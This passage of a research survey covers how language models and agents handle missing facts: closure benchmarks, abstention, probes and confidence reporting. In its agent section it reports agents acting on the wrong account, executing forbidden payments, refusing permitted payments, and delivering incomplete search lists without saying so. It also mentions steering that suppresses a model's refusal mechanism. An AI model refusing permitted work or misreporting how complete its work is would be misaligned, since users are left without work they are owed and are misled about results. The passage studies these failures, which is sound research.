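| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.59% | 78.47% | 56.95% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.61% | 77.43% | 62.15% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.31% | 68.75% | 49.65% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 80.38% | 27.60% | 31.60% | 31.25% |
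| Llama 4 Scout | 71.18% | 18.23% | 4.51% | 52.43% |

(The last two columns cover only the changing scenarios.)

Overall, Llama 4 Scout barely beat the program that ignores the instruction. Mistral Medium scored 96%, but about 41 of its 42 mistakes in an average run were on questions where the local rule makes a missing fact false. Mistral Medium and the two DeepSeek models tended to answer "unknown" on these questions, which is under-closure. None of the three closed a relation that the local rule left open. The two weakest models made both kinds of error. Llama 4 Maverick answered nearly everything correctly, so unclear or mislabelled questions are unlikely to explain the other models' results.

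The scores come from runs at the least random setting. When Belardinelli and colleagues let the models choose their words more randomly, DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy fell 3 points overall but 16 points on the changing scenarios.

Three extensions test whether the same errors affect decisions. In one, the model must approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. When the records justified a denial, every model except Llama 4 Maverick asked for more information in 21% to 46% of cases. In an office, someone would then look for an approval that the records already rule out.

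Another extension divides the evidence between a source that is complete for certain relations and one that is only partial. Mistral Medium again under-closed, treating 29% of the gaps in the complete source as unknown rather than false. DeepSeek V4 Flash now mostly made the opposite error, treating 30% of the gaps in the partial source as false but only 5% of those in the complete source as unknown.

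The last extension is a dialogue in which the facts stay the same but the declaration of which relations are complete changes. At first no relations are declared complete, then all of them are, and then only some. In half of the 100 dialogues, the smaller set still covers the question, so the answer should stay "false". Mistral Medium went back to "unknown" in a third of these and Llama 4 Scout in 97%. Llama 4 Scout was also right in 99% of the turns where the answer should change. A model that changed its answer whenever the declaration changed, without checking what the declaration covered, would get almost the same scores as Llama 4 Scout.

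All the questions come from templates, and the prompt always identifies which relations are complete. The rules contain no "not", so the benchmark does not test the competing interpretations of negation that *Not What You Meant* examines.

### When the model has to judge the source

Most records don't come with a list of which relations are complete, so a reader has to work out what they cover from their title or description. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with CROWN-QA, whose core is 2,500 pairs of questions. Both versions in a pair have the same question and the same list of facts, which doesn't include the item asked about. Only the description of the source differs.

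The question in one pair is whether MLConf 2025, an invented conference, published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. Both versions list the same three titles, none of which contains the phrase. In one version the titles come from the "master index" of the proceedings, so the answer is "no", while in the other they come from the "highlights digest", so the answer is "unknown".

Half of the pairs contrast a complete source with a partial one in this way. In the rest, the weaker source is complete, but its scope is too narrow. For example, an index of the conference's main track can't settle a question about all its tracks.

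Min and colleagues used seven prompts to test two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from Anthropic. Each cell below gives the over-closure rate, then the under-closure rate. Over-closure is the share of "unknown" cases that the model answered with "no", and under-closure is the share of justified "no" cases that it answered with "unknown".

| Prompt | Qwen | Haiku | Gemma |
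|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 37.2% / 21.6% | 40.8% / 11.8% | 76.0% / 0.9% |
| Rule: "no" only if the evidence is complete for the exact question | 26.9% / 13.2% | 13.3% / 19.6% | 44.6% / 5.4% |
| Rule, reasoning step by step | 27.9% / 4.4% | 12.4% / 7.8% | 24.8% / 4.9% |
| Rule, "unknown" if in doubt | 13.0% / 30.6% | 12.1% / 21.7% | 31.0% / 6.8% |
| Rule, then a second look at the answer | 8.8% / 42.3% | 16.6% / 13.1% | 51.8% / 2.0% |
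| Certificate | 20.4% / 14.0% | 13.3% / 11.0% | 55.6% / 1.9% |
| Certificate, reasoning step by step | 24.6% / 4.0% | 17.6% / 6.6% | 40.3% / 1.6% |

Without a rule, all three models over-closed (answered "no" when the correct answer was "unknown") more than they under-closed (answered "unknown" when "no" was justified). Stating the rule raised their average accuracy, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it further. Telling the models to answer "unknown" when in doubt mostly replaced one error with the other. For Qwen, it halved over-closure but more than doubled under-closure. When the models took a second look, Qwen became much more cautious and Gemma less so.

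In the *certificate*, the model writes down what the question covers and what the evidence covers, then judges whether the evidence is complete for the question. This helped Qwen and Haiku but made Gemma worse. In 45% to 72% of the wrong certificates, depending on the model, the first error was in describing what the evidence covered, after the model had described the question correctly.

Among partial sources, the models did worst on those where only the type of source showed that it was incomplete, such as an "activity feed" or a "briefing summary". With the four prompts that Min and colleagues treat as central (no rule, the rule, the rule with reasoning, and the certificate), the models correctly answered 0% to 27.9% of the questions about these sources. Gemma scored zero with three of the four prompts. When the type showed that the source was complete, as with a "master index", the models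 answered 82% to 100% correctly.

The high scores on complete sources are therefore little evidence that the models recognised them as complete, since a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. A better test is whether a model gets both halves of a pair right, which flipping a coin for each answer would achieve in 25% of pairs. On these implicit pairs, no model scored above 17.6% with any of the seven prompts.

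Step-by-step reasoning could also make answers less accurate. Some questions mention a complete source without establishing that the evidence shown is complete. On the partial versions of these questions, adding reasoning to the certificate lowered Haiku's accuracy by 37 points.

Min and colleagues assembled 533 sets of three excerpts from conference proceedings and American drug labels to test whether the pattern holds for real documents. One question is whether the "Warnings and Precautions" section of the label for atropine contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The full section justifies a "no", unlike a single subsection or the label's highlights page, which carries a warning that it leaves out information.

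The results varied more than on the invented questions. With the rule in the prompt, Haiku correctly answered 99% of the questions with complete lists of paper titles, but only 3% of those with partial lists. Qwen, with the same prompt, answered "unknown" to every question about the proceedings, so it got all the incomplete lists right and all the complete ones wrong. Models that have to judge a source for themselves therefore do not always over-close. But for every model and prompt, partial lists were at least as hard as complete lists with too narrow a scope. On the drug labels, where headings and warnings show the limits of an excerpt, the models recognised at least 85% of the incomplete excerpts when they reasoned step by step or filled in the certificate.

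### Is it the task or the models?

Most models under-closed when the prompt declared what was complete, and over-closed when they had to infer it. The two studies have no model in common, so the contrast could come from the choice of models. CROWN-QA allows a partial check, because the same models also answered pairs in which the text states outright whether a list is complete. This is how often they got both halves of a complete-and-partial pair right when the prompt contained the rule and asked for reasoning:

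| Model | Text states the coverage | Only the type of source suggests it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94.9% | 8.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 15.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 99.4% | 6.4% |

Each row describes a single model, so differences between models can't explain these gaps. All three models could apply the rule when the text stated a list's coverage, but they couldn't infer from a phrase like "highlights digest" that a list might leave things out. The over-closure therefore comes largely from the task. DeepSeek V4 Flash's results also support this explanation, because its errors changed direction when the evidence came from two sources.

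The under-closure in ClosureBench is harder to explain. An explicit declaration alone doesn't cause it, because the scores in the middle column are close to 100%. One difference is that ClosureBench's local rule requires the model to look up a relation in a list of complete ones, often after trying to apply an if-then rule. In the dialogues, the models almost always switched to "false" when the prompt declared everything complete, but several did worse when it then declared only part complete. This suggests that checking what the declaration covers is the difficult step. But the results also depend on the model, since the best and worst came from two models in the Llama 4 family.

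The answer options also differ. ClosureBench offers "true", "false" and "unknown", while CROWN-QA offers only two labels. The choice of options can affect how models answer. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *CLEAR* that just adding "I don't know" as an option led models to choose more wrong answers to medical questions.

Settling this would require testing the same models on one set of scenarios, with the same answer options, while separately varying whether the text states the coverage or only implies it and whether the coverage extends to all the records or only some. If every model under-closed on stated partial coverage and over-closed on implied coverage, the cause would be the task. The cause would be the models if each one consistently under-closed or consistently over-closed across all conditions. The scenarios should also include questions whose answer is "yes", which CROWN-QA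 leaves out, and the test should cover the strongest models of late 2026, which neither study tested.

### Agents that act on partial results

Some newer experiments do include more capable models. They test *agents*, which are models that call tools, such as a search function, and act on what the tools return. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave agents requests such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". An agent that cancels the one reservation it has found is assuming that no other reservation fits, which is a negative conclusion from a search. When two reservations did fit, this is how often the agents acted without asking which one the user meant:

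| What the search tool gave the agent | Earlier agents, average | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| One match and no sign of others | 79% | 93–100% |
| One match, with the limit mentioned only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| One match and a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| One match and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The newer models responded well when the result was explicitly marked as incomplete, a sign that most of the 36 earlier agents ignored. They were much less reliable when the warning appeared only in the tool's description. Zhao and colleagues regard the top row as a test of the tool more than of the agent, because the tool in that row had the same description as one that lists every match. An agent that trusted the description had no reason to expect a second reservation.

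Real tools often don't indicate that their results may be incomplete. Zhao and colleagues examined the code of 418 lookup tools, using a model to annotate it. About two in five of the general-purpose tools that cap the number of results didn't show that more records might exist. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, has no field for marking the result of a tool call as partial. Such a field would be a completeness statement for a single lookup.

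The omission can do harm. Zhao and colleagues took a simulated shop from an existing benchmark and added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the person asking for help. When the lookup returned only the added customer, two of the newest models changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five.

Models also tell users that something is false when it is only unknown. *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools* (2026) describes 102 replies in which Qwen 3 32B and a Mistral model said that a computing job did not exist, although the tool had reported only that the job's number was unknown at the port they had queried. A nurse would make the same mistake by checking one ward's list and telling a visitor that the patient was not in the hospital.

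Search engines create a related problem, because they return their best matches even when none answers the question. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, removed the relevant Wikipedia articles from a search index and sometimes replaced the useless results with a message that the search had found nothing reliable. The message raised the rate at which two Qwen3 models declined to answer from 23% to 97%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rate from 28% to 57%. It hardly changed the rate for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, because they answered from memory, correctly in 39% of cases. A gap in the index doesn't show that the model lacks the fact, so answering from memory isn't over-closure.

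A missing fact can also be the one that forbids an action. In one task from *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to pay $42,800. The person who approved the payment may authorise at most $30,000 in one version and $50,000 in the other. The benchmark has 300 such pairs, and the tools can hide the decisive facts. With all the facts visible, GPT-6 Luna carried out a forbidden action in 3% of tasks and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 5%. With facts hidden, the figures were 21% and 33%, although here a task counted as failed if any one of several omissions led to a forbidden action.

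When the agents could query an audit tool that supplied the hidden facts, the rates fell to 3% and 15%. But the agents also had to make the payments that were permitted. GPT-6 Luna retrieved the facts and then acted correctly in both versions only 31% of the time, and Haiku 5.5 only 21%. GPT-6 Luna often refused actions that the retrieved facts permitted.

Agents also produce lists for other people to rely on. Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026), in *MExAS*, asked agents to find every relevant document in collections of thousands, such as all the court opinions that cite certain cases. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex software, found 63% and 70% of the relevant documents on average. In 184 of their 200 runs, they did not acknowledge in the final message that the search was incomplete. Claude Opus 5.5 found 82% and warned that its results might be incomplete in 72 of 100 runs.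 A paralegal given one of the Codex lists without a warning could easily conclude that an opinion missing from it did not cite those cases.

*LLMpedia* (2026) uses a model to check claims against evidence. As a safeguard, its prompt sets a blanket rule that forbids the verdict "refuted" unless the evidence contains a statement that contradicts the claim. Without this rule, a model tends to treat claims that the evidence doesn't mention as refuted. The rule suits excerpts from an encyclopedia, but with a complete list it would make the model answer "unknown" even when an item's absence from the list justifies a "no".

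*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes that software label each lookup as resolved, empty, failed or out of date, and count an empty result as a "no" only if the source's coverage justifies it. If the clinic's database timed out during a lookup, the agent would have to report the failure instead of concluding that Ben has no allergies.

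## Does the answer "unknown" report a real gap in a language model?

Every query that reads the substance field in Cara's row gets the same null. A language model has no such field. "Unknown" is one of the possible answers it could give, so whether it gives that answer may depend on how the question is worded as well as on what information the model lacks.

### An option called "Cerulean"

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, tested the effect of the prompt with 1,000 logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives some facts and a hypothesis that the facts either prove or refute, so "unknown" is never correct. In the current version of the study, revised in 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite averaged 79.4% when they had to choose between "true" and "false". With "unknown" as a third option, they chose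 it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Ling and colleagues call this *abstention inflation*: models abstain from questions they could answer because the prompt offers a way to abstain. (The exact figures may not hold for the public versions of these models. A partner company supplied access to copies on its own hardware, which performed very differently.)

The option's name hardly mattered. When Ling and colleagues replaced "unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", a shade of blue, the abstention rate changed by at most 6.2 points. In one response, the model chose "Cerulean" "as a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option itself triggers the abstentions.

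Their prompts don't support that conclusion. The "Cerulean" prompt still included the question of whether the hypothesis was true, false or undetermined. With "true" and "false" also listed as options, "Cerulean" was the only label left for "undetermined", and a careful human reader would have used it the same way. The two-option prompt had not mentioned "undetermined", so the prompts in the original comparison differed in the question as well as the options. In four-option exam questions, where only the list of options changed, adding "unknown" lowered the score by just 1.2 points.

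The models also chose "unknown" much more often when it was correct. On 600 further puzzles whose facts leave the hypothesis open, they chose it 85.1% of the time. How far a user can trust the answer depends on what share of the puzzles are open. About 71% of the "unknown" answers will be correct if half of the puzzles are open, but only about 22% will be if one in ten is open.

### How many answers did the models know?

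With the third option, the models' accuracy fell by 19.8 points, about what we would expect if they had stopped guessing rather than given up answers they knew. Anyone who guesses between "true" and "false" is right half the time, so a model could score 79.4% by knowing 58.8% of the answers and guessing the rest. If it then stopped guessing, its score would fall to 58.8%. The models scored 59.5% with the third option. The same calculation predicts each model's score on each of the two puzzle sets to within 4 points.

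Ling and colleagues have a better argument, which comes from a rerun. They returned to the puzzles on which the models had abstained and made them choose "true" or "false". About 66% of the answers were correct, and pure guessing would have given 50%. If *a* is the share of answers that the models knew, then

*a* + (1 − *a*)/2 = 0.66, so *a* = 0.32

Out of 100 abstentions, the models would have known 32 answers and guessed the other 68, getting 34 of those guesses right. In the study's appendix, the same calculation puts the share of known answers between 5% and 67%, depending on the model and the puzzle set. The lowest share was for GPT-5.4-nano on the harder set, where it had abstained most, on 69% of the puzzles. Ling and colleagues present this as their clearest case against genuine uncertainty, but the model did no better than chance in the rerun.

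The paper describes 32% as a lower bound, which is correct if the models did no better than chance on the remaining puzzles. But the models could also have reached 66% by leaning slightly towards the right answer on every puzzle, without being sure of any. Abstaining would then be sensible wherever wrong answers do serious harm. The rerun also helped the models by showing them their earlier answer, telling them that the puzzle could be "reasoned out based on objective factors", and asking for new reasoning. The models may have worked out some of the answers for the first time during the rerun.

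One published transcript shows how the "unknown" option can still matter. The puzzle is deliberate nonsense, and the task is to decide whether Kendra is presidential, which takes five facts to prove. GPT-5.4-nano found all five when "unknown" was not an option. When it was, the model found the rule that Kendra is presidential if a certain greenbottle is a thirstiness, looked for a fact stating that the greenbottle is a thirstiness, found none, and answered "unknown". A Prolog program would have gone on to look for rules with that conclusion, but the model answered without doing so.

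The model's explanation would not have revealed this. Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had abstained because the puzzle was too difficult or because the information was insufficient. The models chose insufficient information in 94.6% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and puzzle set, although the information was sufficient in every case. This is less surprising than it looks, because the third option had meant "undetermined given the facts", and a model that repeats its earlier answer will choose insufficient information. But a user who relies on the explanation will look for more facts when the ones given are already enough.

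### Did the right answer get lost on the way?

Ling and colleagues also argue that the models find the right answer and then replace it with "unknown" at the last moment. For their first piece of evidence, they had a separate classifier read the models' written reasoning. When the models abstained, the classifier judged that the reasoning pointed to the right answer in 40.6% of cases and to the opposite answer in 37.4%. They acknowledge that this is statistically no different from an even split.

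Some of those judgements are also doubtful. In one puzzle, Jack is either an employee or a wage earner, and either a human or a phone. All employees are wage earners, and all wage earners are human. The hypothesis is that Jack is a thing and an iPhone. GPT-5.4-nano answered "uncertain", on the grounds that nothing makes Jack an iPhone. Ling and colleagues count this reasoning as reaching the official answer, "false", but it shows only that the hypothesis doesn't follow from the facts, which doesn't make it false. The hypothesis is false only if "either … or" means that Jack can't be both, so that being human rules out being a phone. If he can be both, "uncertain" is correct.

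The second piece of evidence comes from the internal states of Olmo-3-7B, a small open model. A language model processes text in a series of steps called *layers*, and researchers can convert its internal state after each layer into scores for possible next words. When the prompt offered "unknown", the score for that word rose mainly in the last 8 of 33 layers. It rose most in the version trained with *instruction tuning*, which uses examples of requests and good responses. However, nobody measured whether the right answer scored highly in the middle layers. We would also see a late rise in the score for "unknown" if the model had never found an answer.

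The study's explanation for the role of training is plausible. Abstaining because a question has no answer looks the same in training as abstaining because the question is too hard, and both earn the same reward. The model then learns one response for two situations, much as SQL uses one null both for a value that is missing and for a value that doesn't exist. In the Gemma 4 family, instruction tuning made the two smallest models abstain more often but made little difference in the two largest.

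### Open for everyone, or only for the model?

*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a model may answer "unknown". The premises may neither prove nor refute the hypothesis, or they may settle it while the model is uncertain or unstable. If a prompt contains Ana's amoxicillin allergy and the rule linking it to penicillin, the model has enough information to say whether she is allergic to penicillin. An answer of "unknown" then reflects a gap in the model. If the prompt has no entry for Ben and no completeness statement, "unknown" is the correct answer for him.

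To tell these apart, Huang and colleagues use the fact that the answer for a hypothesis fixes the answer for its negation. "True" and "false" swap, and "unknown" stays the same. Their method works as follows:

1. Ask the model about the hypothesis and, separately, about its negation. If one answer is "true" and the other "false", accept them.
2. Wherever the model answered "unknown", ask again. It may keep that answer only if a specific premise is missing, and it has to name the premise.
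3. If only one of the two answers is still "unknown", infer it from the other.
4. If both are, ask two yes-or-no questions: do the premises prove the hypothesis, and do they prove its negation? Accept one "yes" and one "no". Otherwise, return "unknown".
5. If the model called both statements true or both false, ask it to choose between the two consistent readings.

The test used 204 hypotheses written in logical notation, of which 69 were open. The models had to answer without step-by-step reasoning, so the scores understate their ability.

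| Model | Method | Correct | Settled hypotheses answered "unknown" | Open hypotheses answered "true" or "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | one question | 63.7% | 41.5% | 8 of 69 |
| GPT-5.2 | full method | 68.1% | 36.3% | 8 of 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | one question | 42.2% | 72.6% | 13 of 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | full method | 49.0% | 53.3% | 21 of 69 |

The method took between four and five calls to the model per hypothesis. It made Claude answer 34 more hypotheses, with 22 more correct answers and 12 more wrong ones. Eight of those 12 were on hypotheses that the premises left open, so the method removed some correct "unknown" answers along with the mistaken ones.

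Consistency can't show that an "unknown" reports a real gap either, because a model that answers "unknown" to every question never contradicts itself. The second step, in which the model names the premise it lacks, is more useful in practice because someone can check whether that premise is in the records.

### A signal that often comes too late

Models also make the opposite mistake and answer when they should abstain. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, gave 20 models more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer or lack necessary details. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without the dog's weight. Larger models did hardly better than small ones. Two models trained to reason step by step abstained 24% less on average than the versions without that training. They often made up the missing details, and sometimes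 expressed doubt in their reasoning before giving a definite answer. These models are now old, but the mismatch between the reasoning and the answer suggests that a model can detect a gap without reporting it in its answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) draws the same conclusion about reasoning models that attempt unsolvable problems.

Nguyen and colleagues studied the margin by which language models favour answering over abstaining. If one picks an answerable and an unanswerable question at random, the margin is larger for the answerable one about 81% of the time. Typically, about 5% of a model's components largely determine the margin. The components that push towards answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that push towards abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result.

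Amplifying the abstaining components is a crude remedy. The models answered about a third fewer unanswerable questions, but they also abstained on 42% of answerable ones, up from 32%. Nguyen and colleagues got better results by training a small classifier on the components' activity. It decided correctly whether to answer in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, though this gain of 12.2 points shrank to 6.9 on two new sets of questions. A classifier trained on the same number of randomly chosen components gained almost nothing. So the models contain information about answerability that they don't fully use when they answer.

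These experiments cover questions that nobody can answer or that the supplied text doesn't answer. They leave out questions like "When is Adam Kalai's birthday?", which have a definite answer that the model may never have learned.

### Missing facts and unfamiliar names

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) come closer to that case in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, to sort statements into true, false and neither. "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" is neither, because both names are invented, so no model can have learned anything about them. In 16 open models, probes with only two categories often labelled such statements true or false with high confidence, while a three-way probe could distinguish them from true and false statements. The internal patterns for "true" and "false" were not exact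 opposites, so weak support for a statement is not necessarily support for its negation. MYCIN's first design kept belief and disbelief separate for the same reason.

Every "neither" statement contains invented names, so the probe may have learned to detect unfamiliar words rather than facts the model lacks. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad showed that shifting a model's internal state along the "true" pattern changes its output, but they didn't run this test on the "neither" pattern.

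Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, changed how often a model abstains. They compared the internal states that a small model, Qwen3-4B, produced for 64 pairs of questions that differed only in whether they named a real or a fictional thing. Adding the average difference to the model's state made it abstain more, including on questions it could answer, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. They did the same for ambiguous questions and harmful requests. The three differences overlapped only slightly, but enough that subtracting the one for harmful requests changed how the model answered a question about a fictional film character. Instead of abstaining, it invented an actress who had played her. A model's "I don't know" can therefore depend partly on the mechanism that makes it refuse harmful requests.

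Itai and colleagues also describe 2025 research at Anthropic that traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. Internal features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. The model declined to say which sport Michael Batkin plays because the name was unfamiliar. It answered "basketball" for Michael Jordan because the features for familiar names suppressed the default. When the researchers switched on those features for Batkin, the model gave a seemingly random sport.

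This arrangement fails when the name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about a less well-known researcher, it answered that it couldn't name one.

A null works differently because it applies to a single field rather than to everything about a patient. If the clinic's database worked like the model's default, it would return "unknown" for most questions about patients with few records and make up allergies for patients with many.

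The lack-of-knowledge inference also depends on familiarity, but in the opposite way. The better a doctor knows Ben, the stronger the evidence that he has no allergies if she remembers none. In the model, familiarity with a name suppresses the answer "unknown" even when the fact is missing.

### Sixty thousand things that don't exist

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested how models respond to unfamiliar names on a much larger scale. They recombined parts of real names and technical terms into 62,411 new ones, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Octave of Florian", and kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Any information that a model offers about such a thing is invented. These are the shares of responses in which some of the 23 models failed to abstain on a sample of the invented terms:

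| Model | Asked whether the term exists | Asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |

GPT-OSS and Gemini seldom answered yes when asked whether an invented term existed, but they explained about two in five invented terms when the question assumed the terms were real. A database uses the same field to answer whether Cara's substance is missing and what it is. A language model's answers to the two kinds of question can disagree, so it helps to ask whether an obscure term exists before asking about it.

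A low score in the table doesn't prove that a model can detect gaps in its knowledge. The models that abstained most on invented concepts, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on common ones. Across models and types of question, abstention on invented concepts correlated strongly with abstention on rare real ones (0.78) and much less with abstention on common ones (0.31). This makes invented names a reasonable stand-in for rare ones. It also fits the idea that models respond to how familiar a name is rather than to whether the thing it names exists, since rare diseases are real.

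A model can abstain from answering and still make things up in the same response. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found false or made-up claims about related things in 11. When asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B replied that there was no well-documented event of that name, then described a different incident that had not happened either.

### How to find a real gap

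To test whether "unknown" tracks missing facts, researchers need to know which facts a model lacks. They could train a model on documents about invented people and choose what to leave out. Some people would appear in hundreds of documents that never mention their birthdays. Others would appear in only a few kinds of document, but with their birthdays repeated often enough for the model to learn them. If "unknown" tracks familiarity, the model will tend to give birthdays for the first group and abstain on the second. If it tracks missing facts, the model will abstain on the first group and give birthdays for the second, and teaching it one of the missing birthdays should change its answer only for that person.

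The logic puzzles need a different test because their facts are in the prompt. Researchers could keep the question's wording the same and vary only whether "unknown" is on the list. They could also repeat the forced choice in a fresh conversation, without the hint, using five different wordings of each puzzle. If the models can solve 32% of the puzzles and guess on the rest, they should get all five versions right on about 34% of the puzzles. If they instead have a 66% chance of being right on every puzzle, the figure should be about 13%. Both predictions assume that guesses on different wordings are independent. The first result would suggest that the models could solve a third of the puzzles on which they abstained, while the second would suggest that "unknown" was a fair answer to all of them.

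## Can a confidence number say what a language model does not know?

A model that can only answer or abstain has to use its own limit for how much doubt is too much. If it gave a confidence number instead, such as 73%, the user could set that limit. A doctor might accept 73% for a trivia question but not for a drug allergy. For this to work, the number has to be low when the model lacks a fact, influence whether the model answers, and arrive unchanged to the person who acts on it. MYCIN's builders wanted much the same from certainty factors, and several of the difficulties they had have recurred with language models.

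### Reading a number and asking for one

Two methods are commonly used to get a confidence number from a language model. *Token confidence* comes from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. If it assigns 80% to the token "2" on a multiple-choice question, its confidence in option 2 is 80%. *Stated confidence* is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, in figures or in words such as "almost certain".

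Token confidence usually needs correcting. *Temperature scaling* divides the model's raw scores by a fixed number before turning them into probabilities, which changes the model's confidence but not which option it picks. Researchers choose the number that brings confidence closest to accuracy on a set of practice questions. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, that number was 4.1 on one such set. With that number, a raw confidence of 98% on a four-option question becomes 53% if the other 2% is spread evenly.

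Outside multiple-choice questions, token confidence is harder to interpret. Suppose a model gives "paracetamol" a probability of 45% and "acetaminophen" 45%. They are the same drug, so the answer has a combined probability of 90%, but no single token has a probability above 45%. Stated confidence avoids this problem, and it is the only kind users can get from many commercial models, which don't show token probabilities.

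### Does low confidence make a model abstain?

A number could match a model's accuracy perfectly and still play no part in its decision to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this on four models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 3 27B. They used 1,000 factual questions, each with four options, in four phases:

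1. The models had to pick one of the four options. The researchers recorded token confidence and then asked for stated confidence in a separate prompt.
2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth option, abstaining.
3. The researchers altered Gemma's internal state to raise or lower its confidence and counted how often it abstained.
4. The prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%.

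In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its token confidence from the first phase predicted which ones much better than the question's difficulty, subject or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia did. At a confidence of about 77%, the model was equally likely to answer and to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues had not given it that threshold, but they had told it in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer (all of them had one) and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". A less cautious prompt would probably have produced a lower threshold. They left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

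GPT-4o's abstentions did not separate right answers from wrong ones very well. When it had to answer every question, it got 63.7% right. When it could abstain, it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, so 69% of the answers it gave were right. If those answers matched its earlier ones, about 60% of the questions it declined were ones it had previously answered correctly.

In the third phase, the researchers took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and 25 on which it only slightly preferred an answer. They averaged the model's internal states over each group and computed the difference between the averages. On new questions, Gemma abstained 28% of the time without any change to its internal state. It abstained 7% of the time when the researchers added the difference at full strength, and 66.5% when they subtracted it.

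This shows that something inside the model controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that confidence does. The two groups of questions also differed in how close the model had been to abstaining, so the researchers may have amplified a tendency to abstain. Their statistical analysis attributes 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstaining option to the answers. However, Gemma abstains whenever the abstaining option has the highest probability, so that shift is almost the same as the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The extra answers were also slightly less reliable, with about 51% right, compared with 59% of those Gemma gave in its most cautious state.

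### What stated confidence predicts

Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after accounting for token confidence, although it was worse than token confidence at identifying correct answers. Kumaran followed this up in June with *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026). In that study, models answered a question and stated their confidence before being told that they could abstain, then decided whether to show the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know".

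A useful confidence number should be higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen incorrect one. In four models that answered without written reasoning, token confidence was higher for the correct answer in 62% to 80% of such pairs. Stated confidence was higher for the correct answer in 51% to 68% of pairs, and chance would give 50%. On one set of questions, Gemma 4 31B stated a confidence of 100 for over 98% of its answers, which made the number useless there.

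Stated confidence predicted whether the model would go on to show its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, by an average of 16 percentage points across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt. Token confidence predicted both outcomes about equally well.

A gap like this could arise even if stated confidence were the model's best estimate of correctness. If a model shows its answer whenever its confidence is above 60%, the number predicts that decision perfectly but predicts correctness only as well as the model's knowledge of the subject allows. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token confidence could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision (64%, against 50% for chance) but not correctness (49%).

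This argument depends on token confidence capturing nearly everything the model can express about whether its answer is correct. That is plausible for the four models above but doubtful for models that reason step by step, because their uncertainty is spread over the whole chain of reasoning. In four of seven comparisons with such models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token confidence did. These models also showed the gap between predicting the decision and predicting correctness, but its cause is less clear.

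MYCIN's certainty factor for *Pseudomonas* in burn patients similarly combined evidence for a conclusion with reasons for acting on it. A doctor who reads "90% confident" in a model's reply may likewise learn mainly that the model will stick to its answer.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

Training and testing affect how readily models abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extend their 2025 argument for deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer and none for abstaining. A model with probability *p* of being right then earns, on average:

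*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

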